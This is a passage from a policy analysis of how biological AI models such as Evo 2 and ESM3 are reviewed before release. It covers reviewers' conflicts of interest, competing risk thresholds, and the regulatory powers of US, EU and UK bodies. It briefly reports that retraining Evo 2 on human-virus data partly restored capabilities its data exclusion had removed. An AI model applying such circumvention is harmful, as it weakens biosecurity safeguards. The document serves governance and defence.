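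Many of the critics come from the same small group. Three of the five people who wrote *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* had also written the 2024 *Science* article, which lists all three at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research centre in Baltimore. Two of the five worked with Hernandez-Boussard on the 2025 test of safeguards.

The centre's researchers also have an interest, because the centre could gain money and influence if their proposals were adopted. They have argued that voluntary reviews are insufficient. To replace them, Hanke and colleagues call for expert working groups to define dangerous capabilities and set the criteria for reviews, and suggest that a new organisation could coordinate the effort. If governments or funders agreed, they would need people to do this work, and the centre would be an obvious candidate. Any organisation that sells model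 testing has a similar interest when it argues for more testing.

The paper acknowledges that ties can make reviewers too lenient, for instance by leading them to exaggerate a model's benefits. A paid reviewer could also be too severe, because its clients might wonder why they needed it if it kept finding that models were harmless. Critics who want developers to disclose their reviewers' interests should therefore disclose their own. The 2024 article did list its authors' funders, including the philanthropic organisation Open Philanthropy.

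These interests are a reason to check the critics' arguments, and most are easy to check. For example, anyone can read the 2024 commitments and see that they don't specify an evaluation method. The critics' ties would matter more if the critics became reviewers, because readers might then have to accept their verdict on a test without seeing it.

### How the National Academies disclosed ties

When an institution can't avoid using experts with ties, it can at least tell readers about those ties. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is an example. The Academies, which advise the United States on science, produced it at the Defense Department's request. It studies a whole field rather than a particular model, but the Academies faced the same shortage of experts without ties.

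The National Academies published a biography of each of the 12 committee members, including relevant publications and work. They disclosed that Lynda Stuart, one of the two chairs, directed the Institute for Protein Design and had co-written the Responsible AI x Biodesign commitments. Heidi Howard was a bioethicist at Google DeepMind and led its tests of language models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Patrick Boyle was chief scientific officer of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Ethan Jackson worked for Microsoft, and Bradley Malin advised the company on privacy technology. The National Academies even disclosed that Gigi Kwik Gronvall had spent ten days as an expert participant in research for OpenAI.

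Having worked for a developer is a different kind of dependence from being chosen or paid by one. Several committee members had worked for AI developers, according to their biographies, but the Academies assembled the committee, and the Defense Department and the National Academy of Sciences funded the study. The committee had full responsibility for the final text. However, the department helped define the study's scope, according to the acknowledgements, which gave it some influence over the conclusions.

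Readers have to check several sources to learn about these affiliations. The list of members at the front gives only Howard's post at University College Cork, and her role at Google DeepMind appears in an appendix. The front of the book also lists Brian Hie of Stanford and the Arc Institute as a consultant and thanks him for a commissioned paper on AI models, but readers need the Arc Institute's own announcement to learn that he co-led the Evo 2 paper. His knowledge of these models made him a sensible choice for a technical introduction, and it is also why readers would want to know which model he had built.

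The National Academies also named the nine people who reviewed the draft and the two who oversaw that process, which lets readers look for connections. One of the nine, Dawn Meyerriecks, also sat on one of the three boards under which the study ran. However, the reviewers did not see the final draft or have to endorse it, and their comments remain confidential, so readers can't tell whether any of them objected.

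### Keeping what insiders know

Developers can reasonably answer demands for independence by saying that they understand their models best. They know what went into the training data, which experiments failed and where the published benchmarks overstate the model's abilities. Hanke and colleagues give this argument some support by noting that many biological AI models have a specific purpose, so their builders know the intended abilities before training starts. An outsider with a week's access could easily miss something a team member would notice at once. The outsider's mistake could also do more damage than a developer's, because readers would be more inclined to believe an independent reviewer who found no problems.

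But knowing a model well is different from knowing how someone might misuse it. *AI and biosecurity* argues that voluntary assessment won't be enough, partly because developers lack expertise in biosecurity and partly because academics are under pressure to publish quickly. A good review needs the team's knowledge of the model and someone else's knowledge of the threat. The main difficulty is deciding who draws the conclusion.

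One solution is for developers to explain the model, suggest tests and correct factual errors, while people without a stake in the release judge the evidence and write the findings. Finance offers a precedent. Duflo and colleagues note that two US laws, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Dodd-Frank reforms, restrict the other services that auditors and rating agencies may provide to firms they assess. Under a similar rule, Hernandez-Boussard could still have advised the Evo 2 team as she did, but somebody else would have reviewed the model.

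Hanke and colleagues recommend at least two independent reviewers for each case, mainly for consistency, since experts can interpret a phrase such as "reasonably anticipated" quite differently. A second reviewer can also reduce bias, but does little if both reviewers have the same tie to the developer, such as having studied under the laboratory's head. A sensible pair might be a specialist who has built similar models and a biosecurity expert who has never worked with the developer.

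They also propose an anonymised registry of past decisions, which would help to expose vague criteria by showing how often reviewers disagree about similar models. If the registry removed reviewers' identities, nobody could tell whether those with ties to developers were more lenient. Recording the type of tie without the reviewer's name could solve this.

Recording dissent is even easier. Each reviewer can write down a judgement before hearing the other reviewers' views or the developer's response, and the developer can publish any disagreement alongside its reply. Martin and colleagues came close to this when they summarised the three opinions they received on Protein Set Transformer. A written objection is particularly valuable from an insider, who has the most to lose by objecting and may know something no outsider would think to ask about.

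Repeat checks would carry over more directly than any other part of the Gujarat reform. A second team could rerun a random sample of the developer's tests on the same version of the model and compare the scores. The developer's specialists would still design the tests, but they would know that somebody might catch a careless or selective result. Repeat checks would work for measurements, such as how well a model predicts the effects of mutations, but much less well for a judgement that the benefits of release outweigh the risks.

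All these measures take time, and unpaid reviewers can give only a limited amount. In Gujarat, the researchers set the auditor's fee high enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. A university group that releases its model for free may have no budget for such fees, and if it found the money, it would be paying its own reviewers.

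## Why there is no shared risk threshold

Two reviewers with no ties to a developer can read the same test results and give opposite advice, because nobody has told them how much risk is too much. A common standard could settle three separate matters: which models need a review, how reviewers measure risk, and the score at which a developer must limit or cancel a release. Drink-driving law similarly sets out whom the police may test, how they measure alcohol, and the reading at which a driver loses their licence.

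Existing proposals for biological AI models mostly cover which models to review and how to measure their risk. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, comes closer than most to setting a release limit, because it ties a tool's risk level to who may use it. Such limits are rare partly because people who agree on exactly what a model can do can still disagree about how much danger is worth accepting in return for faster vaccine design.

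Companies that make frontier language models have set their own risk limits, so it is possible to set them. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes how three of these companies rated their models as of mid-2026. Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known kinds of biological weapon, but that it fell short of a higher threshold for novel weapons. It applied stronger safeguards to the model. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology and chemistry, and Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had reached an alert level but not the higher critical level. Each company wrote its own scale, so readers can't compare the ratings directly. The scales also measure how much a chatbot would help a would-be attacker, so they are poorly suited to protein models, which don't answer questions and are usually used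 by experts.

### Computing power

The computing power used in training is the easiest measure to apply, because developers know it in advance and outsiders can estimate it from the size of the model and its training data. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, which the next administration revoked, required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences that took more than 10²³ operations (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*). The 2024 *Science* article *AI and biosecurity* set its compute threshold for mandatory evaluation a thousand times higher, at 10²⁶.

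A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of data, that a model reads. By this rule, a model with a billion parameters would have to read nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach 10²³ operations. Biological AI models are mostly so small that nearly all would fall below even the lower threshold.

Small models that fall below both compute thresholds could still be dangerous. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, treats it as an open question how well compute tracks the capability and risk of these tools. A small model trained on detailed measurements of one family of viruses could be more worrying than a huge one trained on plant genomes. Developers who adapt someone else's model do very little training themselves, so they would stay under both thresholds unless the rule also counted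 the original model's training.

### Training data

A model's training data are a more direct clue to what it can do. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data |
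| 1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect humans |
| 4 | Enhanced forms of such traits, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics |

Data at level 0 would stay unrestricted, and controls would tighten at higher levels. The names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems do not correspond. The scheme governs access to new data, not the release of models, although a reviewer could apply it to a model by asking for the highest level of data that the developer used. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on biological data in general, though not these particular levels.

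Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model's abilities stay close to the information in its training data, so they rank functional data (laboratory measurements of what a virus does) above the virus's bare sequence. They acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. They present their levels as hypotheses to test, and the levels will need redrawing if large models can work out function from sequence in general.

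Data controls could also slow useful work. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a researcher at the University of Virginia, calls the scheme compelling but asks how it would have worked early in that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. This addresses much of the concern, except in an outbreak's first weeks, when few people know how significant it will be.

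### Capabilities of concern

Pannu and colleagues would judge a model by what it can do rather than by its compute and data. They take the kinds of experiment that US policy on dual-use research already singles out and match each with an ability that an AI model might acquire, such as one related to how easily a pathogen spreads. When they published the list in May 2025, they judged that only one of their examples had been fully achieved and scientifically validated. They would test first for abilities that could lead to pandemics in people, or to similar events in animals, plants or the environment.

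Pannu and colleagues prefer to define risk by a model's capabilities rather than by lists of named pathogens, which many biosecurity rules use. Modern biotechnology can move traits from one organism to another, so a list soon becomes incomplete and can make people complacent. But they concede that lists set clear boundaries, which make a policy easy to follow. Capabilities don't set such boundaries, so a reviewer who knows which ability to look for must still decide how well a model has to perform to be a concern.

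*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, gives an invented example of such a decision. Over three rounds of consultation, eight experts agree that a score of 45–65% on a test is moderately concerning and that anything higher is highly concerning. A developer who fixed such numbers before running the test would find it much harder to explain away a bad result. But the numbers would apply only to that test, and somebody would have to repeat the exercise for each ability and each kind of model.

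The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, considers it unclear whether such tests are worth running, partly because creating them is hazardous. It thinks literature reviews and expert consultation could guide any later testing.

### The Global Risk Index

The think tank and RAND, an American research institute, combined several measures in their Global Risk Index. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a presentation by a member of RAND's European branch, describes the method in six steps. The researchers defined eight categories of tool, from protein engineering to the automation of experiments. They searched for tools in each category and found 1,131 (Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107), then narrowed these to 57 of the most advanced. They surveyed when and where the tools had appeared, assessed each of the 57 for capabilities relevant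 to misuse, maturity and availability, and combined the assessments into one score.

The researchers rated 13 of the 57 tools red, meaning that they recommend action, and 15 amber, which calls for a case-by-case follow-up assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 61.5% of the red tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open source. Chan and colleagues report that 82.5% of all 57 had at least one open component.

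The share of red tools that are open may be high partly because availability is part of the score. The finding that capability and access are uncorrelated comes from the same 57 tools but does not have this problem.

Including availability also complicates using the index as a release limit. An unreleased model is not available to anyone, so it could score low until its developer publishes it. To avoid this, the developer would have to score the model as if it were already released. The researchers built the index to find existing tools that deserve a closer look, and a red rating does not oblige a developer to do anything.

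Outsiders can't see which tools are red. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name the 57 tools, which they interpret as a deliberate precaution against misuse. Because the index withholds the names, they had to assemble a substitute list from Epoch AI's data to study how two countries govern such tools. They acknowledge that their list leaves out influential protein models, including ESM3.

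The ratings will also become outdated quickly, because most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, to track and assess new tools as they emerge. *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes public summaries on a website and more detailed assessments for trusted government users only.

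The Observatory will also offer developers a calculator that takes a model's characteristics and their release plans and returns a calibrated estimate of risk, with suggestions for voluntary safeguards. Asking about release plans addresses the problem of availability, because a developer could compare the score for open weights with the score for managed access. If many developers used the calculator, their self-reviews would finally cover the same questions and use the same units. RAND adds that the calculator will provide these estimates "without functioning as a safety certificate". This warning is sensible because developers supply the answers and RAND has not described any way of checking them.

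RAND published another scoring method in February 2026, in *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*. According to Marshall and colleagues, it combines the capacity of the person or group using AI with the risk of the change they want to make to a virus. This is a reasonable way to assess an attack, but it does not give a model a single score. A developer who releases open weights does not know who will use them, and would have to assume a user before scoring the model.

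### Evo 2 under each measure

The Arc Institute's Evo 2 shows how widely these measures disagree. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. The rule of thumb gives:

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

The rule is rough, but the result is so far from both compute lines that a moderate error would change nothing.

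| Measure | Result for Evo 2 | Does the model need attention? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations (2023 order) | About 22 times over | Yes, the developer must report it |
| 10²⁶ operations (2024 proposal) | About 45 times under | No |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | Level 0 | No |
| Capabilities of concern | Weak on human viruses as released, somewhat better after retraining | Depends on the version tested |
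| Global Risk Index | No public rating | Unknown |
| RAND's 2026 scoring tool | Varies with the user and the intended change | No single answer |

Evo 2's training data fall into level 0 because the Arc Institute left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Including them would have raised the data to level 1 but barely changed the compute, so a compute threshold doesn't reflect this exclusion, which is the model's main safeguard. The data levels, in turn, don't measure the model's size.

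Retraining can also change a model's capabilities. In the 2025 test of Evo 2's safeguards, researchers retrained the model on data from 110 viruses that infect humans. Chan and colleagues report that the retrained model gained a modest ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. The new data belong at level 1 or above, but the extra training was tiny compared with the 9.3 trillion letters used to train the original model. Reviewers who tested only the released model could reasonably conclude that it had little capability of concern. Since anyone can download and retrain it, they would learn more by also testing a retrained copy.

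Nobody can look up whether Evo 2 was one of the 57 or how the index rated it. Its weights are public and researchers have used its designs to make working viruses that infect bacteria, which would tend to raise its marks for availability and maturity. Its mark for misuse-relevant capabilities is harder to guess. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses Evo 2 to illustrate how fast design tools are advancing towards models that could help develop new pathogens. Because that claim is about where the technology is heading, it should not be read as a rating of Evo 2.

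### Whether one line can fit every model

Many of the same people worked on several of these schemes, so rivalry doesn't explain the disagreement. Doni Bloomfield and Jaspreet Pannu helped write both the data levels and the list of capabilities. Allison Berke and Moritz Hanke, who also helped write the data levels, are on the Observatory's team. These researchers have tried one measure after another because each misses something.

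One argument against a shared threshold is that biological AI models vary too much. The Frontier Model Forum says that their risks differ, and that many only classify or check things, or serve defensive purposes. Zakaria, who presented the index, warns that rigid categories miss borderline cases and that existing benchmarks and definitions lag behind the technology. A model's risk may also depend on what people connect it to. For example, a language-model agent could operate a difficult tool for someone who lacks the training, and RAND notes that there are still few assessments of such combinations.

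The sceptic can add that a limit should rest on a tested account of how harm would occur, and that no such account exists yet. Sara Hooker of Cohere Labs and co-authors reviewed the research on AI and biological risk and found that it was at an early stage and often speculative. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* says that scientists and policymakers do not fully understand how capable frontier models are, or how much harm they could enable. A numerical limit based on such incomplete knowledge could be badly wrong, and once it is in a rulebook, people may treat it as settled science.

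These are good reasons to be wary of a fixed limit on release, but much weaker reasons to oppose a fixed rule about which models to review. If the review rule is too strict, somebody spends time on a harmless model, whereas a wrong release limit blocks a useful model or allows the release of a dangerous one. The sceptic also overlooks the thresholds that developers already apply in private. Google DeepMind must have had some view of what would count as a "material uplift" in risk when it reviewed AlphaFold 3, and that view rested on the same immature research.

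A standard would depend less on one number if it included rated examples. A panel would rate several well-known models and publish its reasons, and later reviewers would place a new model between two of them. *Mitigating Risks from Dual Use Research*, by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly asks the US government for worked examples or minimum thresholds for laboratory work, and for a questionnaire like one the Netherlands Biosecurity Office already offers.

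Different kinds of models would need different reference points for a risk threshold. Chan and colleagues distinguish five achievements that give some of these reference points a rough order: predicting a structure, improving an existing sequence, designing a protein, writing a genome and making a living organism. They also stress that a new sequence is not dangerous merely because it is new.

The secrecy of the index is an obstacle because developers can't compare their model with an unnamed tool. A panel could get around this by publishing its low-rated examples, which would be little help to an attacker, and showing the high-rated ones to reviewers in confidence.

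### How closely raters agree

A shared scale is of little use if two people who apply it to the same model reach different scores. Published figures on such agreement are easier to find in computer security than in biology, and they give only a rough idea of what to expect in biology. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports a small test in which two assessors each scored 30 security measures from 0 to 3. They gave the same score on 18 measures (60%) and came within one point of each other on 29 (96.7%).

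The higher figure is reassuring only if neighbouring scores lead to the same decision. Suppose a developer must withhold any model that scores 2 or more. If one assessor gives a model a 1 and another gives it a 2, their scores are within one point of each other but lead to opposite decisions about release. Anyone who proposes a threshold should therefore report how often assessors' scores fall on the same side of it.

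In the security study, the assessors disagreed most where a document described a security practice without evidence that anyone enforced it. Reviewers of biological AI models would face the same problem with safeguards that developers report but nobody has verified. The ambiguous cases in the study got the lower score, and a standard for biology could adopt the same rule.

Agreement was much higher in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a system that lets AI agents make payments. Eight raters worked through two practice examples, then judged 21 factors for each threat. The researchers calculated a severity band from each rater's answers instead of asking raters to pick one. Any two raters' answers led to the same band 92% of the time, and 111 of 120 ratings matched the band from the original rater's scores.

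The practice examples cannot be credited with the whole difference, because the two studies rated different things on different scales and the 92% includes agreement that would have arisen by chance. But reviewers do seem to answer narrow factual questions more consistently than a broad question about danger, and RAND's calculator could benefit from this. Testing the idea in biology would take little effort. Several reviewers could score the same 20 public models without consulting one another, and the organizer could publish the spread of scores without naming the models.

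### Revising the line

A threshold for this technology would need regular revision whatever it measured. Developers have trained several genomic models with more than 10²³ operations since 2023, and a compute threshold meant for exceptional models will include more ordinary ones as computing gets cheaper. The data levels would also need to change if models learned to infer function from sequence. A standard could carry a date and version number so that readers knew which version a developer had applied. A fixed review every year or two would give developers some warning of changes. A stricter threshold would not affect open weights that developers had already released under an older version.

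## Who has the power to overrule a developer

A risk threshold affects a release only if someone can act on it. Critics who complain that nobody can overrule a developer's review of its own model are often thinking of a regulator that could veto the release. Outside bodies can also have weaker powers, some of which would still change what developers do.

### Five degrees of authority

From weakest to strongest, an outside body may have the power to:

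- advise the developer, who can ignore the advice
- demand information, such as test results or access to the model
- delay a release for a fixed time
- attach conditions, such as managed access in place of open weights
- forbid the release

A body with a strong power, such as forbidding a release, usually also needs weaker ones, such as demanding information. If it can't demand information, it has to rely on whatever the developer chooses to mention. The weaker powers can also be useful alone, because requiring a developer to hand over its risk assessment also requires it to write one.

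A university or company can stop its own staff from releasing a model, but that is still self-review. For most biological AI models, government bodies in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom can only advise.

### Federal orders and voluntary testing in the United States

The executive order of October 2023 required companies with models above its compute thresholds to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. It gave no agency the power to delay or block a release. Because the order referred to companies, it was unclear whether a university laboratory had to report. Evo 2 exceeded the order's threshold for biological models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the Arc Institute released the model.

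The government's main civilian tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Its official task is to develop guidelines and best practices for the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. The administration's AI Action Plan also has CAISI evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, including biological ones. But the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* points out that CAISI conducts these evaluations in partnership with the developers.

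In May 2026 CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their leading models in classified environments before deployment, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports more than 40 CAISI evaluations so far and describes the agreements' aim as "voluntary product improvements". CAISI may learn a great deal about a frontier model this way, but it can only advise the model's developer.

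President Trump signed a further order, number 14409, on 2 June 2026. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. These agencies also set the score that makes a model a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers who take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order explicitly gives no authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements. A protein model with no cyber capabilities would not qualify for the scheme even if its developer volunteered.

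The gap exists partly because no single agency is responsible for filling it. In June 2025, more than 50 experts met in Washington to discuss AI and biology. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), they described responsibilities as split across agencies, jurisdictions and the private sector, with much of the innovation happening outside government.

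### Informal control over frontier models

The US government exercised much more power over frontier language models in 2026 than its June order describes. Within two weeks of the order, a government directive halted foreign use of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites the episode as further evidence that developers need a more stable regulatory system. On 26 June the government allowed some US companies to have Mythos, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026).

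By mid-July, two people familiar with the matter had told CNBC that the administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In the same story, a White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) described the change as a shift of power from the companies to the government. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

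These events show that a government can stop a model without a licensing law, at least when a large company supplies it from its own computers. They also give some support to people who would rather leave decisions with developers, because unpublished criteria are as hard to check when officials apply them as when a developer does. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the June order's standards and decides which models meet them, with no outside check. It recommends adding independent research centres as assessors.

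On 29 September, the White House also secured voluntary safety commitments from six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The universities and institutes that build most biological AI models have not signed the accord.

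### State laws and federal bills

The law firm Pillsbury notes that California and New York both have laws on frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires developers to publish information about their safety practices and report serious incidents. It does not give the state power to block a release.

The California law excludes biological AI models mainly through its compute threshold. As passed, it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, far more than Evo 2 used. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. California's fullest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which would exempt a university or a small company anyway. Google's revenue is far higher, but AlphaFold 3 still falls outside the law because it was trained with too little compute. California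 also requires a frontier model to be designed for "generality of output", and a protein model might fail that test at any size.

Other states and countries could adopt these definitions. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

Members of Congress have proposed much stronger powers. A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.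 The same month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus in Congress and that the president still opposed regulation.

By early December, three more bills were under consideration. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

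| Bill | Who would test the models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Federal safety standards, with power to block release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before any release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

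Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders under it to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. For biological AI models, the most important part of each bill is its definition of an advanced or frontier model. If Congress copies California's compute threshold, even a full licensing system would exclude Evo 2 and nearly all smaller models.

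### ESM3 under the EU's AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that these duties should apply to ESM3 but probably don't at present.

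Their case for including ESM3 starts with a chain of seven steps, from the intention to cause harm to the release of a biological agent. They judge that ESM3 could plausibly make four of the steps easier. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective and based on the model's documentation rather than measurements. They also acknowledge that other researchers think current biological tools add little real-world risk. The chain also combines practical obstacles, such as getting into a laboratory, into a single step. Their argument justifies asking for a risk assessment, but it does not show that ESM3 is dangerous.

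The legal difficulty is the term "general-purpose". The Act requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", but does not specify whether many tasks within one science would count. Its explanatory recitals support both readings. One suggests that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by methods such as filling in missing parts of the data. ESM3-open has 1.4 billion parameters. The only examples in another recital are models that handle text, audio, images or video.

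The Commission took the narrower view in its 2025 guidelines. It treats a model as showing an indication of being general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. It gives models of weather or physical systems as examples that are not general-purpose. ESM3 generates proteins, so on this reading it is not general-purpose either. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

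A general-purpose model is automatically classified as carrying systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a smaller one. The criteria for designation mention biological sequences as a type of input or output, which Qureshi and colleagues reasonably take as a sign that lawmakers had biological models in mind. But the Commission can designate only a model it already considers general-purpose, so the question about language has to be settled first.

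Qureshi and colleagues also appear to have made an error about compute that weakens their case for the downloadable version. They attribute 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to the smallest ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens of training data. The usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹

Their figure is about 165 times higher than this and fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better. ESM3-open therefore fails the Commission's language test and probably falls below its compute threshold too. If the Commission dropped only the language test, the guidelines would cover the largest ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale offers through an interface with safety filters, but still not ESM3-open, which anyone can download and alter.

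Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies. The Commission could designate ESM3 under a broader reading of the Act, which they consider the quickest option. It could also revise its guidelines, which it can do alone. Lawmakers could separate systemic risk from general purpose, though that would take much longer. The EU could also use other laws, such as its export controls, which do not list the weights of biological AI models.

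None of the first three would necessarily help with a typical university model. A university group could often claim the Act's exemption for scientific research more easily than a company that sells commercial licences.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models that companies agree to share. The government set up the institute without statutory power to demand a model or stop its release.

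| Body or law | Strongest formal power | What it covers | Power over a typical biological AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Advise | Models that developers agree to share | Advise, if invited |
| June 2026 order (US) | Test before release, with the developer's consent | Models with advanced cyber capabilities | None |
| SB 53 (California) | Demand information | Models above 10²⁶ operations | None |
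| AI Act (EU) | Withdraw or recall | General-purpose models with systemic risk | None, on the Commission's 2025 reading |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Advise | Models that developers agree to share | Advise, if invited |

### A federal agency for a narrow class of models

The 2024 *Science* article *AI and biosecurity* proposes that Congress authorize a federal agency to have a narrow class of biological AI models independently evaluated before release, and to impose safety measures if needed. These could include limiting access or requiring developers to offer a model only through a programming interface. The agency would have the power to attach conditions, although an interface-only rule would effectively ban developers from publishing open weights.

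A model could enter the class in two ways. It could be trained on very large amounts of biological data with compute above the article's 10²⁶ threshold, though even Evo 2 used far less than that. Or it could be trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that are not widely available, such as new measurements that link a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread. In the near term, nearly all the agency's work would come from this second route. Officials would need to know what data a developer had used, so developers would need to be under a duty to tell them.

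The rules would apply regardless of who funded the research, because companies build some of the leading models without federal money. A US law would also have wide reach. In the article's review of 59 publications on biological models, 58% had a US author, as did 18 of the 20 models with the most training compute. Other governments would have to cover the rest, and the article calls for them to align their rules so that developers can't avoid regulation by moving.

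The article includes several protections for developers. Officials would fix thresholds in advance, use automated and standardised tests where possible, and have enough money to work quickly. They would also start from a presumption of openness, so the government would have to justify restricting a model, rather than the developer having to justify releasing it. These protections answer much of the worry about arbitrary decisions, but they leave open how strong the government's evidence must be. If officials needed proof that a model would cause harm, they would almost never restrict one, but if they needed only a plausible story, the presumption would give developers little protection.

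Developers could also object on constitutional grounds. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, so a ban on publishing weights would probably face a court challenge. It is less clear whether the same protection extends to weights, which people neither write nor read.

### Human research and drug trials as precedents

*AI and biosecurity* argues that society already does not rely on scientists' voluntary promises in other risky work. Researchers with US government funding must get approval from a review board before they study people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires private companies to meet ethical standards in the trials that support a new drug. The federal government also oversees a small amount of dual-use research.

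Human-subjects research is a good precedent for making scientists wait for permission. Review boards can require changes or refuse a study, and researchers have worked under these rules for decades. It is a weaker precedent for outside review, because a university's board usually belongs to the university. The boards also protect identifiable people who take part in a study, whereas a dangerous model could harm people with no connection to it. Under US rules, review boards are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. Misuse of a published model is one of those effects, so the agency would have to consider a kind of risk that these boards deliberately exclude.

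Drug regulation is a better model for independent review and the power to overrule a developer. Companies run the trials, but FDA staff examine the evidence and can halt a trial or refuse approval. The FDA has this leverage because a company can't legally sell a new drug without approval. A laboratory that gives its AI model away has no sales to lose, so the law would need some other penalty.

The evidence is also different. A drug trial measures benefits and side effects in patients, but regulators can't allow an epidemic in order to measure how much a model contributes to it. The article suggests harmless substitutes, such as testing whether an automated system can make a benign pathogen, but a reviewer then has to judge how much the result shows about dangerous ones. A drug company must also show that its product is safe and effective before selling it, whereas the proposed agency would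 presume that a model should be open. The FDA is therefore a precedent for regulating private research, but its terms are much stricter than those the article proposes.

### What a late decision can achieve

The value of these powers depends on when an agency can use them. If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can withdraw access after a problem is found. The government halted foreign use of Mythos after people had started using it. If Anthropic had published the weights, the directive could not have reached the existing copies. A shutdown order under the House bill would have the same problem with any open model.

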